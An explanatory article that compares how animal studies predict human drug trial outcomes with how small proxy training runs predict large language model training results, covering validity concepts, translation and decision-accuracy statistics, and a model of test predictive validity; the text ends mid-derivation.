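# Why animal results often fail in human trials, and what that says about small training runs as predictors of large ones

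## How drugs reach human trials and how training recipes reach large runs

Drug developers test a candidate medicine in cells and animals before they give it to people. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, similarly try a change on small models before they commit to a large one. In both fields, the cheaper early test is sometimes misleading. Medicine has the longer record of such failures. Few treatments that work in animals become approved drugs, and researchers have spent decades working out why. Their explanations suggest what might also go wrong with small training runs, though some may not apply there.

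### From cell assay to Phase III

In ischaemic stroke, for example, a clot blocks an artery to part of the brain, and the cells there begin to die. A neuroprotective drug would keep those cells alive for longer.

Work on such a drug often begins with a test on cells in a dish, called a cell assay. Researchers might deprive cultured neurons of oxygen and glucose, add the compound to some dishes but not others, and count the surviving cells. This is a primary pharmacodynamic study by the definition of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, because it investigates how a substance acts on its intended target in the body and what effect it has. Researchers run these studies early, in cells or live animals, and generally without following the formal quality rules called good laboratory practice.

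Researchers next test the compound in animals with a condition that resembles the disease. To test a stroke drug, for example, they block an artery in the brains of rats, give some of the rats the compound, and later measure the volume of the infarct, the brain tissue that has died. A benefit in these animals is the main reason to think the drug might help patients.

Safety needs separate studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires developers to find out whether a drug can cause serious harm before any person takes it. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, from the University of Florida, divides this work into *in vitro* tests (outside a living body) and *in vivo* tests (inside one). According to FDA's *Step 2*, a public guide to this stage, the studies are usually not very large, but they must provide detailed information on doses and toxicity and follow good laboratory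 practice. They need not always involve animals. A rule that FDA (2026) announced on 21 September removes wording that could suggest that only animal tests count as safety evidence. Developers may use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models where appropriate. Animal studies are still permitted, and the standard of evidence is unchanged.

The developer then applies to the FDA for permission to start human trials, submitting the animal and toxicity data, the manufacturing details and the trial plans. Reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or to put them on hold. FDA's *Step 3* describes the three phases that follow:

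- **Phase I** enrols 20 to 100 people for several months. They are usually healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs go to patients with that cancer. Researchers adjust the dosing in light of the animal data and find out how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are.
- **Phase II** enrols up to several hundred people who have the disease, for several months to two years. It gives early evidence on whether the drug works and more evidence on side effects, but it is too small to settle whether patients benefit.
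- **Phase III** enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. Its purpose is to show whether the drug benefits a specific population. Because it is larger and longer, it also exposes side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

A Phase III trial is normally a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance either to the drug or to a control group that receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ systematically only in the treatment. Where possible the trial is also blind, so that neither patients nor doctors know who received what. In a stroke trial the outcome is typically how disabled the patients are some months later. Van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) report in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* that the compound NXY-059 reached this stage after showing substantial benefit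 in a range of animal studies of stroke, and then failed in large randomised trials.

Trials of this size are scarce because each one needs hundreds or thousands of people with the right disease (for stroke, people who reached a hospital within hours), takes years, and exposes participants to a drug that may harm them or do nothing. There may soon be fewer per drug. The FDA's default used to be two such trials before approval, but in February 2026 two of its leaders announced a new default of one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, sets out how developers can rely on a single trial. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, shows how relying on one trial increases the risk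 from supply failures. If a supply failure has a 4% chance of spoiling any given trial, a developer running two independent trials has a 0.16% chance of ending up with no intact result, compared with 4% for a developer running one.

### From proxy run to target run

A language model is a program that predicts text using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and a procedure called the optimizer slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The long first stage of training, on trillions of tokens of general text, is called pretraining.

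The training recipe is everything the developers control about training. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) include the architecture, the optimizer, the data and even the random seeds. Some parts are hyperparameters, which the developers set before training starts. For example, the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size is how much text the model processes between updates.

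Developers judge the result mainly by validation loss and benchmarks. Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, so lower is better. Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks with a score, such as the share of school mathematics problems the model solves.

Most companies keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger one trained on 5.5 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and batches of 8 million tokens; the smaller one used half the learning rate and batch size. Pretraining the larger model, including two short later stages on specialised data and long documents, took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). This was a target run, the term used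 here for the large run whose outcome the developers care about.

Suppose the developers are deciding whether to add mathematics text to the training data. They could test this directly by training the 32-billion-parameter model twice, with and without the extra text. Instead, they use proxy runs, which are training runs with much less compute (the total amount of calculation). In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the three-step method they developed for Olmo 3, whose data sources include FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text.

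1. Train a "swarm" of small models that differ only in their data mixture, so that some see a lot of mathematics and others little. The models have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens each. The default is three runs for every source or topic in the mixture, plus three more, which comes to 75 runs for 24 topics.
2. Score every small model on a set of tasks, and fit a curve for each task that relates the score to the mixture.
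3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average score, with a limit on how often the model may reread a scarce source. The large model then trains on that mixture.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one of these proxy runs needs about a two-millionth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter run, and all 75 together need less than a ten-thousandth.

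The models in step 2 are too small to do better than chance on many mathematics benchmarks, so their scores cannot distinguish a good mixture from a bad one. The Olmo developers therefore measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, and express it as a loss per byte of answer text. This loss changes smoothly even while the model still gets every problem wrong.

A run can be small in more than one way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) distinguishes proxies with fewer parameters from proxies that keep the target's architecture but train on far fewer tokens. The Olmo swarm reduces both parameters and tokens. There is also no fixed size that counts as small. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the larger one, so a model they released as a product was in the same size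 range as their experimental models.

A further option is to train proxies at several sizes and extrapolate. When researchers plot validation loss against model size and data, the points tend to lie on a smooth curve, called a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the proxy runs. E is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and the two fractions shrink as the model and the data grow. With a curve for the recipe that includes the extra mathematics and another for the recipe that lacks it, developers can ask which would be lower at the target size. The two curves may cross, which is a reason to fit them at all rather than compare two models at one small size.

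Developers can do few large runs because each one takes so much money and time. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) treats full-scale pretraining on every candidate data mixture as infeasible. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their first finished 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure covers one pass with a recipe they had already chosen. The most advanced models need tens of thousands of GPUs, and König and colleagues describe design decisions at a scale so large "that models can only be trained once".

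### Four kinds of validity

A rat experiment and a proxy run can each go wrong in several places, and it helps to have names for them. König and colleagues take theirs from the social sciences, where methodologists long ago sorted the ways in which an experiment can mislead. They start by defining the quantity that a developer wants to know, the recipe-specific treatment effect:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

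Here ψ is the training recipe, a is the change (the "treatment", a word borrowed from medicine), y is the outcome, and ∅ means no change. E is the expected value, an average over random variation the developers cannot control. For a given recipe, the effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. If the large model would average 62 points on a mathematics benchmark with the extra text and 58 without (invented numbers), the effect is 4 points.

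The effect of a change to a training recipe depends on the rest of the recipe. Extra mathematics may help a model whose data contained almost none but do nothing for one whose data already contained plenty. Drug effects also depend on who takes the drug and when. A neuroprotective compound could work if given within an hour of a stroke but be useless by the next morning.

**Statistical validity** concerns whether a finite, noisy sample gives a reliable estimate. Ten rats may show a smaller infarct by luck. A single pair of proxy runs may also show a gain from mathematics text by luck, because two runs of the same recipe can end with slightly different scores. Using more rats or more runs makes the estimate more reliable.

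**Internal validity** is the extent to which a study shows that the treatment caused the observed difference in the system tested. If the surgeon happened to block the arteries of the treated rats less completely, their infarcts would be smaller with or without the drug. Van der Worp and colleagues note that infarct size varies widely even among inbred rats, partly because of differences in how completely the artery is blocked, and they recommend randomising after the injury. A similar mistake with models would be to compare published models that trained on a lot of mathematics with others that did not, because the mathematics-heavy ones may also be newer and better in other ways. Comparing two proxy runs that differ only in the mathematics text avoids this problem.

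**External validity** concerns whether a real effect in one system also holds in the system of interest, such as whether an effect in rats holds in patients, or an effect at 30 million parameters holds at 32 billion. König and colleagues call a proxy with the scaled-down recipe ψ′ externally valid when τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). Many decisions don't require this equality. A developer deciding only whether to add the text needs the effect to have the same sign at both sizes, and one choosing among several mixtures needs their order to hold. The effect can even change with size, if it changes predictably enough for a scaling law to capture.

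**Construct validity** is the extent to which an experiment's treatment and measurement represent what the researchers want to learn about. Infarct volume, the amount of brain tissue killed by a stroke, is only a stand-in for a patient's ability to walk and speak again. A model's loss on the correct answer is a stand-in for its ability to solve mathematics problems. The treatment can be a stand-in too, as when researchers briefly train a finished model on mathematics text (fine-tuning) to learn what the same text would have done during pretraining.

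König and colleagues admit that the line between external and construct validity can blur. They treat a problem as one of external validity when researchers ask the same question about a different recipe, and as one of construct validity when a substitute treatment or outcome changes the question. Medical writers do not always draw the line there. Van der Worp and colleagues, for example, count an animal model that poorly reflects the human disease as a failure of external validity.

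König and colleagues name external validity, whether a result carries over to the target, as the key threat for proxy models. They argue that the other three kinds of validity are easier to secure. Developers control a proxy run completely, which almost guarantees internal validity, and they can do many runs, which takes care of statistical validity. A proxy model in the strict sense also keeps the original treatment and outcome, so it normally raises no new problem of construct validity. The argument is persuasive for strict proxies, but the Olmo procedure doesn't quite qualify as one, since it replaces the benchmark score as well as shrinking the model. König and colleagues say the threats add up in such combinations, so the Olmo mixture depends on assuming both that the effect of a mixture carries over from small models to large ones and that a lower loss on correct answers goes with more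 solved problems.

More proxy runs, however careful, cannot remove the external threat. König and colleagues argue that only additional experiments at a larger scale can verify predictability across scale. Similarly, only trials in people can verify that a result in rats holds for patients. Drug developers routinely get that check, because a Phase III trial has a control group and so measures the drug's effect in people directly. A target run usually has no control, so if the 32-billion-parameter model turns out well, its developers know that the whole recipe worked but not what the mathematics text contributed.

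## How often small-scale results hold up in each field

Researchers in both fields have tried to count how often the early test is right. In medicine, they mostly track therapies from the first animal study and see how many reach patients. Unlike drug developers, language model researchers can train every option at the larger size, including those that did badly in the proxy runs, and compare the two rankings.

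### Therapies followed from animals to approval

The broadest medical count comes from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 122 systematic reviews (surveys that gather the studies on a question by a stated search method) of whether treatments carried over from animals to people. The reviews covered 54 diseases, 4,443 animal studies and 1,516 clinical studies. For each of 367 therapies, the researchers looked up the first animal study, the first study in people and the first randomised trial, and checked whether the FDA had approved the therapy or British or Swiss guidelines recommended it. The summary after the abstract gives 376 therapies, apparently with two digits swapped.

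Drug development is slow, so the headline rates include only the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half of these reached a human study of some kind, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% reached approval. For all 367 therapies the rates are 45%, 36% and 4%. They also vary a great deal by disease:

| Disease group | Therapies | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
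|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| All groups, including others | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |

Therapies for circulatory diseases make up well over half the sample, and almost none were approved. Roughly one in ten of the other 115 therapies won approval. The rates for the small groups are based on very few therapies; the 20% for cancer is three out of 15.

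For 31% of the therapies tested in people, the first animal study was published after the first clinical one. Those animal studies can't have predicted the first clinical results, although they may have helped to explain them.

The scoping review *Animal to human translation* (2019) summarises several older, smaller counts. Hackam and Redelmeier (2006) followed highly cited animal studies and found that about a third led to randomised trials. Perel and colleagues (2007) compared systematic reviews of six treatments in animals and in people, and the results agreed for three. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed 101 articles in which researchers promised a new treatment or preventive measure based on animal data. Only 16 of these reached clinical trials, and 12 had a positive result, which is 75% of those tested but 12% of all those promised.

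### How 86% and 5% can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also report an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems hard to reconcile with a 5% approval rate. The 86% was not calculated as the share of cases in which the results agreed, though that is the natural reading and how Lluís Montoliu, a geneticist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, understood it.

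It used the 62 therapies that had at least five published animal studies. For each therapy, the researchers compared the share of animal studies with a positive result and the share of clinical studies with a positive result. If eight of ten animal studies and seven of ten clinical studies were positive (invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. Pooled over the 62 therapies, the ratio was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.92. (The methods section describes the ratio the other way up, but animal studies were positive more often, so a value below 1 must have the clinical share on top.)

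A ratio near 1 means that positive results were about equally common in the two kinds of study. It doesn't show that the animal results picked out the right therapies. Suppose someone shuffled the clinical records among the 62 therapies, so that a stroke drug's animal studies stood beside a cancer drug's trials. Meta-analysts normally pool such ratios by averaging their logarithms, and the logarithm of each ratio is

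log(clinical share) − log(animal share)

Shuffling would destroy any real agreement but change neither average, so the result would still be about 0.86, apart from the effect of each therapy's weight in the pooling.

The 86% and the 5% also concern different stages. Of every 100 therapies in the main sample, about 50 never reach a human study, 10 reach one but not a randomised trial, 35 reach a randomised trial but are not approved, and 5 are approved. The first 50 lower the approval rate but are left out of the 86% because they have no clinical studies.

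A "positive" study is also much easier to obtain than an approval. Ineichen and colleagues included pilot studies and case series, accepted a benefit on any outcome, and classified each study by its authors' conclusions. By these criteria, 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials were positive. A drug can have several positive studies and still not meet a regulator's requirements.

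Researchers have not settled on a better way to score agreement between species. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen and co-authors used simulated data to compare several measures from replication research and found that none was best in every situation.

### The dispute over the 5% figure

Drug approval depends on more than whether the animal result was right. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute told the Science Media Centre that a large share of the drugs that drop out do so between randomised trials and approval, for reasons that may have little to do with the animal models. Trials are expensive, approval is bureaucratic, and a newer treatment may overtake the drug.

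Ineichen and colleagues cite melatonin and stem cells for stroke as treatments that did well in animals and early human trials but have not become standard care. They think it more likely that both kinds of early study are unreliable, since many lack randomisation and blinding, and that stricter trials then expose the error, than that strict trials and regulators screen out treatments of real value. If they are right, agreement between animal studies and small early trials is poor evidence that a therapy works, because both may be biased in the same direction.

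Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, answered the objection after reading 86 works that cite the original count. Sueur accepts that the 5% does not directly measure the failure of animal models, because drugs also miss approval for commercial, financial and manufacturing reasons or because of badly designed trials. But Sueur argues that when a drug proves ineffective or toxic in people, the animal result did fail to carry over, and such cases belong in the count. Sueur also cites evidence that doesn't depend on approval. Drugs that worked in animals have failed to help patients with diseases as different as traumatic brain injury and gastric cancer, and the measured effects tend to shrink when researchers run animal studies more rigorously.

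The reply is right about what the 5% includes, but it doesn't show how much of the loss each cause explains. Sueur overstates the argument from rigour. Smaller effects in careful studies suggest that careless studies exaggerated the benefit, but showing that careful studies also predict badly would require comparing them with human trials. Sueur, who wants to replace animal experiments and classified all 86 works alone, also argues that unpublished negative studies inflate the 86%. That is mathematically possible, because the ratio would be exactly 1 if journals published only positive animal and human studies.

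The sample may also be biased toward success. Ineichen and colleagues warn that reviews of translation may be more common in fields where some therapies have already succeeded, which would make even 5% an overestimate.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition of success and covered only acute injuries, such as spinal cord damage and burns. It reviewed 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of new treatments in rats, mice and other small animals. One in five of the studies tested a treatment that later went to human trials, and those studies included 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify. Three of the drugs, or 3.6%, won approval as the first drug of their kind for the condition tested in the animals (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 10.1%). Four more won approval for that condition with some qualification,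 and 29 won approval only for a different one. Fifteen definitively failed in trials, including progesterone for brain injury, which 12 of the animal studies had tested. The rest had only regional approval, were still experimental, or were supplements with no route to approval.

All 83 of these drugs had already reached human trials, so the 3.6% should be compared with the approval rate from Ineichen and colleagues for therapies that reached any human study, about 10%, rather than with the earlier 5%. The rate depends just as much on the definition of success. It rises to 8.4% when Entwistle and colleagues add the four qualified successes, and to 49% when they count approval for any condition in any region.

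### Proxy runs checked against their targets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice of pretraining data using 25 corpora, or collections of text. It used a target model size small enough to train a model on every corpus, so that winning and losing data could be compared at that size. Some corpora were well-known public collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others were variants made by removing the computer code, filtering more strictly for quality, or mixing two collections in different proportions.

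On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its data), for a total of 1,050 models across all the corpora. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest, and used fixed rules to set the learning rate and batch size for each model size. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for Olmo 3.

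The outcome was average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For any two corpora, the true winner was the one with the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds. Magnusson and colleagues then calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs for which the proxy runs pick the true winner:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

P is the set of all pairs of corpora, ŷ is the score that the proxy runs give or predict, and y is the score at the target size. The bracket counts 1 when the two differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Take four corpora with invented scores:

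| Corpus | Proxy score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 52 |
| B | 35 | 50 |
| C | 32 | 47 |
| D | 31 | 46 |

The proxy runs put only one of the six pairs, A and B, in the wrong order, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, compared with an average of 50% for coin tosses. Decision accuracy counts every wrong pair equally. Here, a developer who trusted the proxy ranking would choose B and lose two points, while a mistake over C and D would not have affected the choice, since neither was a contender for first place.

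Models of 150 million parameters ranked the real corpora with a decision accuracy of about 80%. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, so the small models ranked about 240 pairs correctly and 60 incorrectly. Each small model used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Some of the errors probably involve near-ties, because the target scores are noisy. On most benchmarks, scores from repeated 1-billion-parameter runs on the same corpus could have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

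How well small models predicted the ranking of the corpora varied widely by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute already ranked the corpora usefully. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, needed far more compute. SocialIQA, about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only models that predicted the ranking better than chance were partly trained versions of the target models. Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how far apart the corpora score on a benchmark and how much the score changes when only the random seed changes. If the corpora's scores are close together and vary a lot with the seed, a small experiment can't rank them.

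Scaling laws might be expected to do better than a ranking at one size, since they allow for curves that cross. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting them. The standard version first fits the loss L to training compute C, and then fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

None of the eight scaling-law methods gave better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same compute. Five of them forecast the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models to within about three points on average, which is respectable but too coarse to separate two corpora whose models differ by one point. The simple ranking's success also implies that corpora seldom change rank between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues are cautious about this, because the plotted trends often cross and they find it hard to tell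 a real crossing from noise. They tested fairly simple scaling laws at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, so a better method may still beat the ranking.

Scoring the small models on the probability they gave to the correct answer (adjusted for its length) instead of on accuracy did help. The Olmo developers use a similar score. For most small models, it predicted the accuracy ranking at the target size at least as well as accuracy did. On HumanEval and MBPP, two coding tests, it raised decision accuracy from roughly chance to 80%. On several benchmarks, including MMLU's exam questions, decision accuracy passed 80% with 0.01% of the target compute, about what a 10-million-parameter model uses. The advantage disappeared for small models trained with at least a tenth of the target compute, where plain accuracy tended to predict better.

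On two mathematics benchmarks, neither measure from the small models predicted which corpus would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. However, the small models' answer probabilities did predict those of the larger models, with a decision accuracy above 80%.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six test sets. For each test set, they measured how closely a small model's losses across the ten datasets correlated with those of the 760-million-parameter model. The correlation was generally high for models of 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest model. For models of 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, it stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.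 On HellaSwag, the small models' losses tracked those of the large model even when the small models answered no better than chance.

A high correlation across ten datasets is easier to achieve than it may seem. Some of the ten came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and others from methods that select text for a particular task. Differences that large can produce a high correlation even if the proxies misrank datasets with similar results. A second experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, which used proxies to choose individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model, also gives reason for caution. The chosen data beat a random selection at every proxy size, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the target's.

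More recently, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, searched for the best sequence of filtering steps to apply to a pool of 90,000 training examples. They scored each resulting subset by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on some of the subsets. The rankings of those subsets at the two model sizes had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). Wu and colleagues call this an approximate signal, and it comes from one check over less than a fivefold difference in size. In their main results, the best method that used a single selection rule changed with model size. Selecting for diverse instructions did best at 1.5 billion parameters, while selecting for relevance to the task did best at 3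 billion, where it led the diversity rule by 0.7 points.

### Why the two sets of rates cannot be compared directly

The gap between an 80% decision accuracy and a 5% approval rate doesn't show that proxy runs are far more reliable than animals, because guessing would score much higher on the first measure. A proxy run has to pick the better of two corpora, so even a useless one would be right half the time. If only 2% of candidate compounds can help patients, picking compounds at random would succeed 2% of the time.

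This base rate has a large effect. A test might pass 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are good, it passes 400 good ones and 100 bad ones, so 80% of those that pass are good. If only 20 are good, it passes 16 good ones and 196 bad ones, so only 7.5% of those that pass are good. The test is equally good in both cases, and its likelihood ratio, the pass rate among good candidates divided by the pass rate among bad ones, is 4 in both. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (2026) relies on likelihood ratios to limit the distortion from how common each side effect is. Neither the approval counts nor *DataDecide* provides a likelihood ratio.

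The therapies and the training corpora were also selected differently. The medical count includes only therapies that had a published animal study and that a reviewer later thought worth tracing into human trials. Drugs that fail in animals seldom reach people, so nobody knows how many of them would have worked. *DataDecide* trained full-size models on all 25 of its corpora, whatever the small runs showed. Those corpora range from lightly filtered web text to heavily filtered collections, and pairs that differ so much may be easy to rank. Late in a project, a developer more often chooses between versions that differ only slightly. *DataDecide* also warns that its corpora may not represent future ones.

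The fields also define success differently. A corpus only has to score higher than another by any margin, while a drug has to be safe and effective enough for a regulator, and somebody has to pay for the trials. *DataDecide* does not measure the closest counterpart to the 5% in model training, which would be what share of the changes that helped in proxy runs ended up in a finished large model.

The target models were small, too. A 1-billion-parameter run in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. By the same rule, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴, or 1,500 times as many. Magnusson and colleagues mention an earlier set of models, Pythia, that went up to 2 × 10²² but compared only two corpora. The 80% figure applies to a fiftyfold increase in compute. The Olmo developers chose their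 data mixture with proxies that used about two million times less compute than the target run, and none of these experiments measured decision accuracy across a gap that wide.

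## Why the quality of a test can matter more than the number of candidates tested

A developer with a fixed budget can run a cheap test on many candidates or a better test on a few. Drug companies have invested heavily in cheap tests. In high-throughput screening, for example, robots add each compound in a large library to a protein that may matter in a disease, and record which ones bind to or block it.

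*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that new techniques in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules, and that the cost of screening a library of molecules has fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, and drug candidates began to fail in human trials more often than they had in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the tests in use had become slightly worse at predicting what happens in patients, and they built a mathematical model of drug selection to find out whether a slight decline could cancel such large gains in speed.

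### A score, an outcome and two thresholds

In the model, every candidate has a test score, Y, and a true outcome, R, such as how well the drug would work in patients. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Scannell and Bosley assume that Y and R follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each has a bell curve and a single correlation, ρ, describes how they are related. This correlation is the test's predictive validity. On a plot of R against Y, the candidates form an oval cloud, which becomes a straight line when ρ is 1 and the test ranks every candidate correctly, and a circle when ρ is 0 and the score is useless.

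Two thresholds divide the plot. The developer takes forward every candidate that scores at least y_t, which is a vertical line, and a candidate counts as good if its outcome is at least r_t, which is a horizontal line. Everything to the right of the vertical line passes the test, but only the candidates in the upper right corner are good as well. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of passed candidates that turn out to be good, is therefore a ratio of two areas, with each part of the plot weighted by how many candidates lie there:

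PPV = P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t)

The number of candidates tested affects where the vertical line, the threshold for entering human trials, is set. A company can afford only a limited number of human trials, so the more compounds it screens for each trial, the higher it can set the threshold. A threshold of 2.32 standard deviations above the mean passes one candidate in 100, and one of 3.09 passes one in 1,000.

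Scannell and Bosley calculated the PPV for a wide range of correlations and thresholds, with good candidates making up either 1% or 0.001% of the total. Over much of that range, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the PPV more than screening ten times as many candidates. They expect most people in drug discovery would regard a tenfold increase in screening as large and a 0.1 change in a correlation as too small to notice.

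The same formula shows where this holds. If 1% of candidates are good, the PPV works out as follows:

| | Passing the top 1 in 100 | Passing the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 13% | 34% |
| ρ = 0.6 | 19% | 52% |
| ρ = 0.5, with ten times as many candidates | 23% | 46% |

Improving the test would help a developer more than screening more compounds if the developer already screens 10,000 for each one taken forward, but less if the developer screens only 100. When the test is very poor, though, screening more hardly helps. With ρ at 0.1, going from the top 1 in 10,000 to the top 1 in 100,000 raises the PPV only from 2.6% to 3%.

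### Several weak tests in a row

Drug developers seldom rely on a single test, and it seems reasonable to hope that several mediocre tests add up to a good one.

Scannell and Bosley compared such series in a case where one candidate in ten is good and only the top tenth of all candidates can reach each test's threshold. Within a series, every test has the same correlation with the outcome and with the other tests. A perfect test would find one success for every ten candidates screened. The number of candidates per success rises to 14 for a single test with ρ of 0.9, 33 for two tests with ρ of 0.7, and 70 for three tests with ρ of 0.6. The single test also has a higher PPV than either series.

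A series of tests is wasteful because a candidate has to pass all of them, and each one wrongly rejects some good candidates. Adding tests does mean that a larger share of the candidates that pass are good, but weak tests require many candidates for each success. Four tests with a ρ of 0.3 require about 739 candidates per success, and 52% of those that pass all four are still bad.

A second test can even lower the PPV if it mostly repeats the first. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in patients and 0.8 with the second test. If the second test's correlation with the outcome is below 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, then among candidates with the same score on the first test, those that score higher on the second will on average do worse in patients. A high second score then mainly indicates that the candidate has some property that raises scores on both tests but doesn't help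 patients.

Scannell and Bosley conclude that agreement with another test doesn't make a test valid. The same is true of proxy runs. If a data mixture performs best at 30 million parameters and again at 60 million, the second result may show only that the mixture suits very small models.

Tests add more information when they are largely unrelated to each other, so developers learn much more from measuring toxicity, absorption and benefit together than from measuring any one of them alone. But few candidates do well on several unrelated tests, so developers need to start with more of them.

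### Antibacterial drugs before and after mass screening

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives antibacterial research as a clear example of companies choosing quantity over quality. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in live animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened about ten million compounds against specific bacterial targets, usually proteins. The early screens were more productive, although they were tens of thousands of times smaller.

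A test on an isolated protein leaves out most of what an antibiotic has to do. A compound may block the protein but fail to get inside the bacterium, or the body may break it down before it reaches the infection. An infected mouse recovers only if the compound reaches the infection intact, gets inside the bacteria and blocks the protein there.

The history fits the model, but it doesn't prove that a lower ρ was the cause. By the 1990s doctors already had many good antibiotics, so a new one had to meet a higher standard to be worth developing. That raises r_t and makes good candidates rarer, which lowers the PPV even if the tests stay the same. Early researchers may also have found the easiest drugs first. Scannell and Bosley distrust that explanation because people who offer it rarely say what made those drugs easy to find, other than that someone found them early.

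They hypothesize that good tests fall out of use because they succeed. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion led to safe and effective drugs, which later became cheap generics and left companies with little reason to look for more. Cell lines grown from tumours have led to too few good cancer drugs to end the search, so researchers have kept using them for decades. As the best tests fall out of use, the average quality of those that remain declines. This is plausible but hard to check, since candidates that fail an early test almost never reach patients.

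Better tests have also opened up fields of research. Research on drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly was impractical until scientists invented the replicon, a system that reliably copies the virus's genetic material in cultured cells. Companies could then use it to screen compounds and improve the promising ones.

Proxy runs don't become redundant in this way. Even if a small model predicts the best recipe perfectly, its developers will need to choose again for the next large model.

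### Choosing among training recipes

A developer comparing training recipes usually wants the best one available, so the natural question is how good the winner of the proxy runs will be on average. Under the same assumptions, the outcome of a recipe at the target size is

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where Y is its proxy score and ε is random variation unrelated to that score, with an average of zero. Picking the highest Y among N recipes doesn't favour a high or low ε, so the winner's expected outcome is

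ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normal variables)

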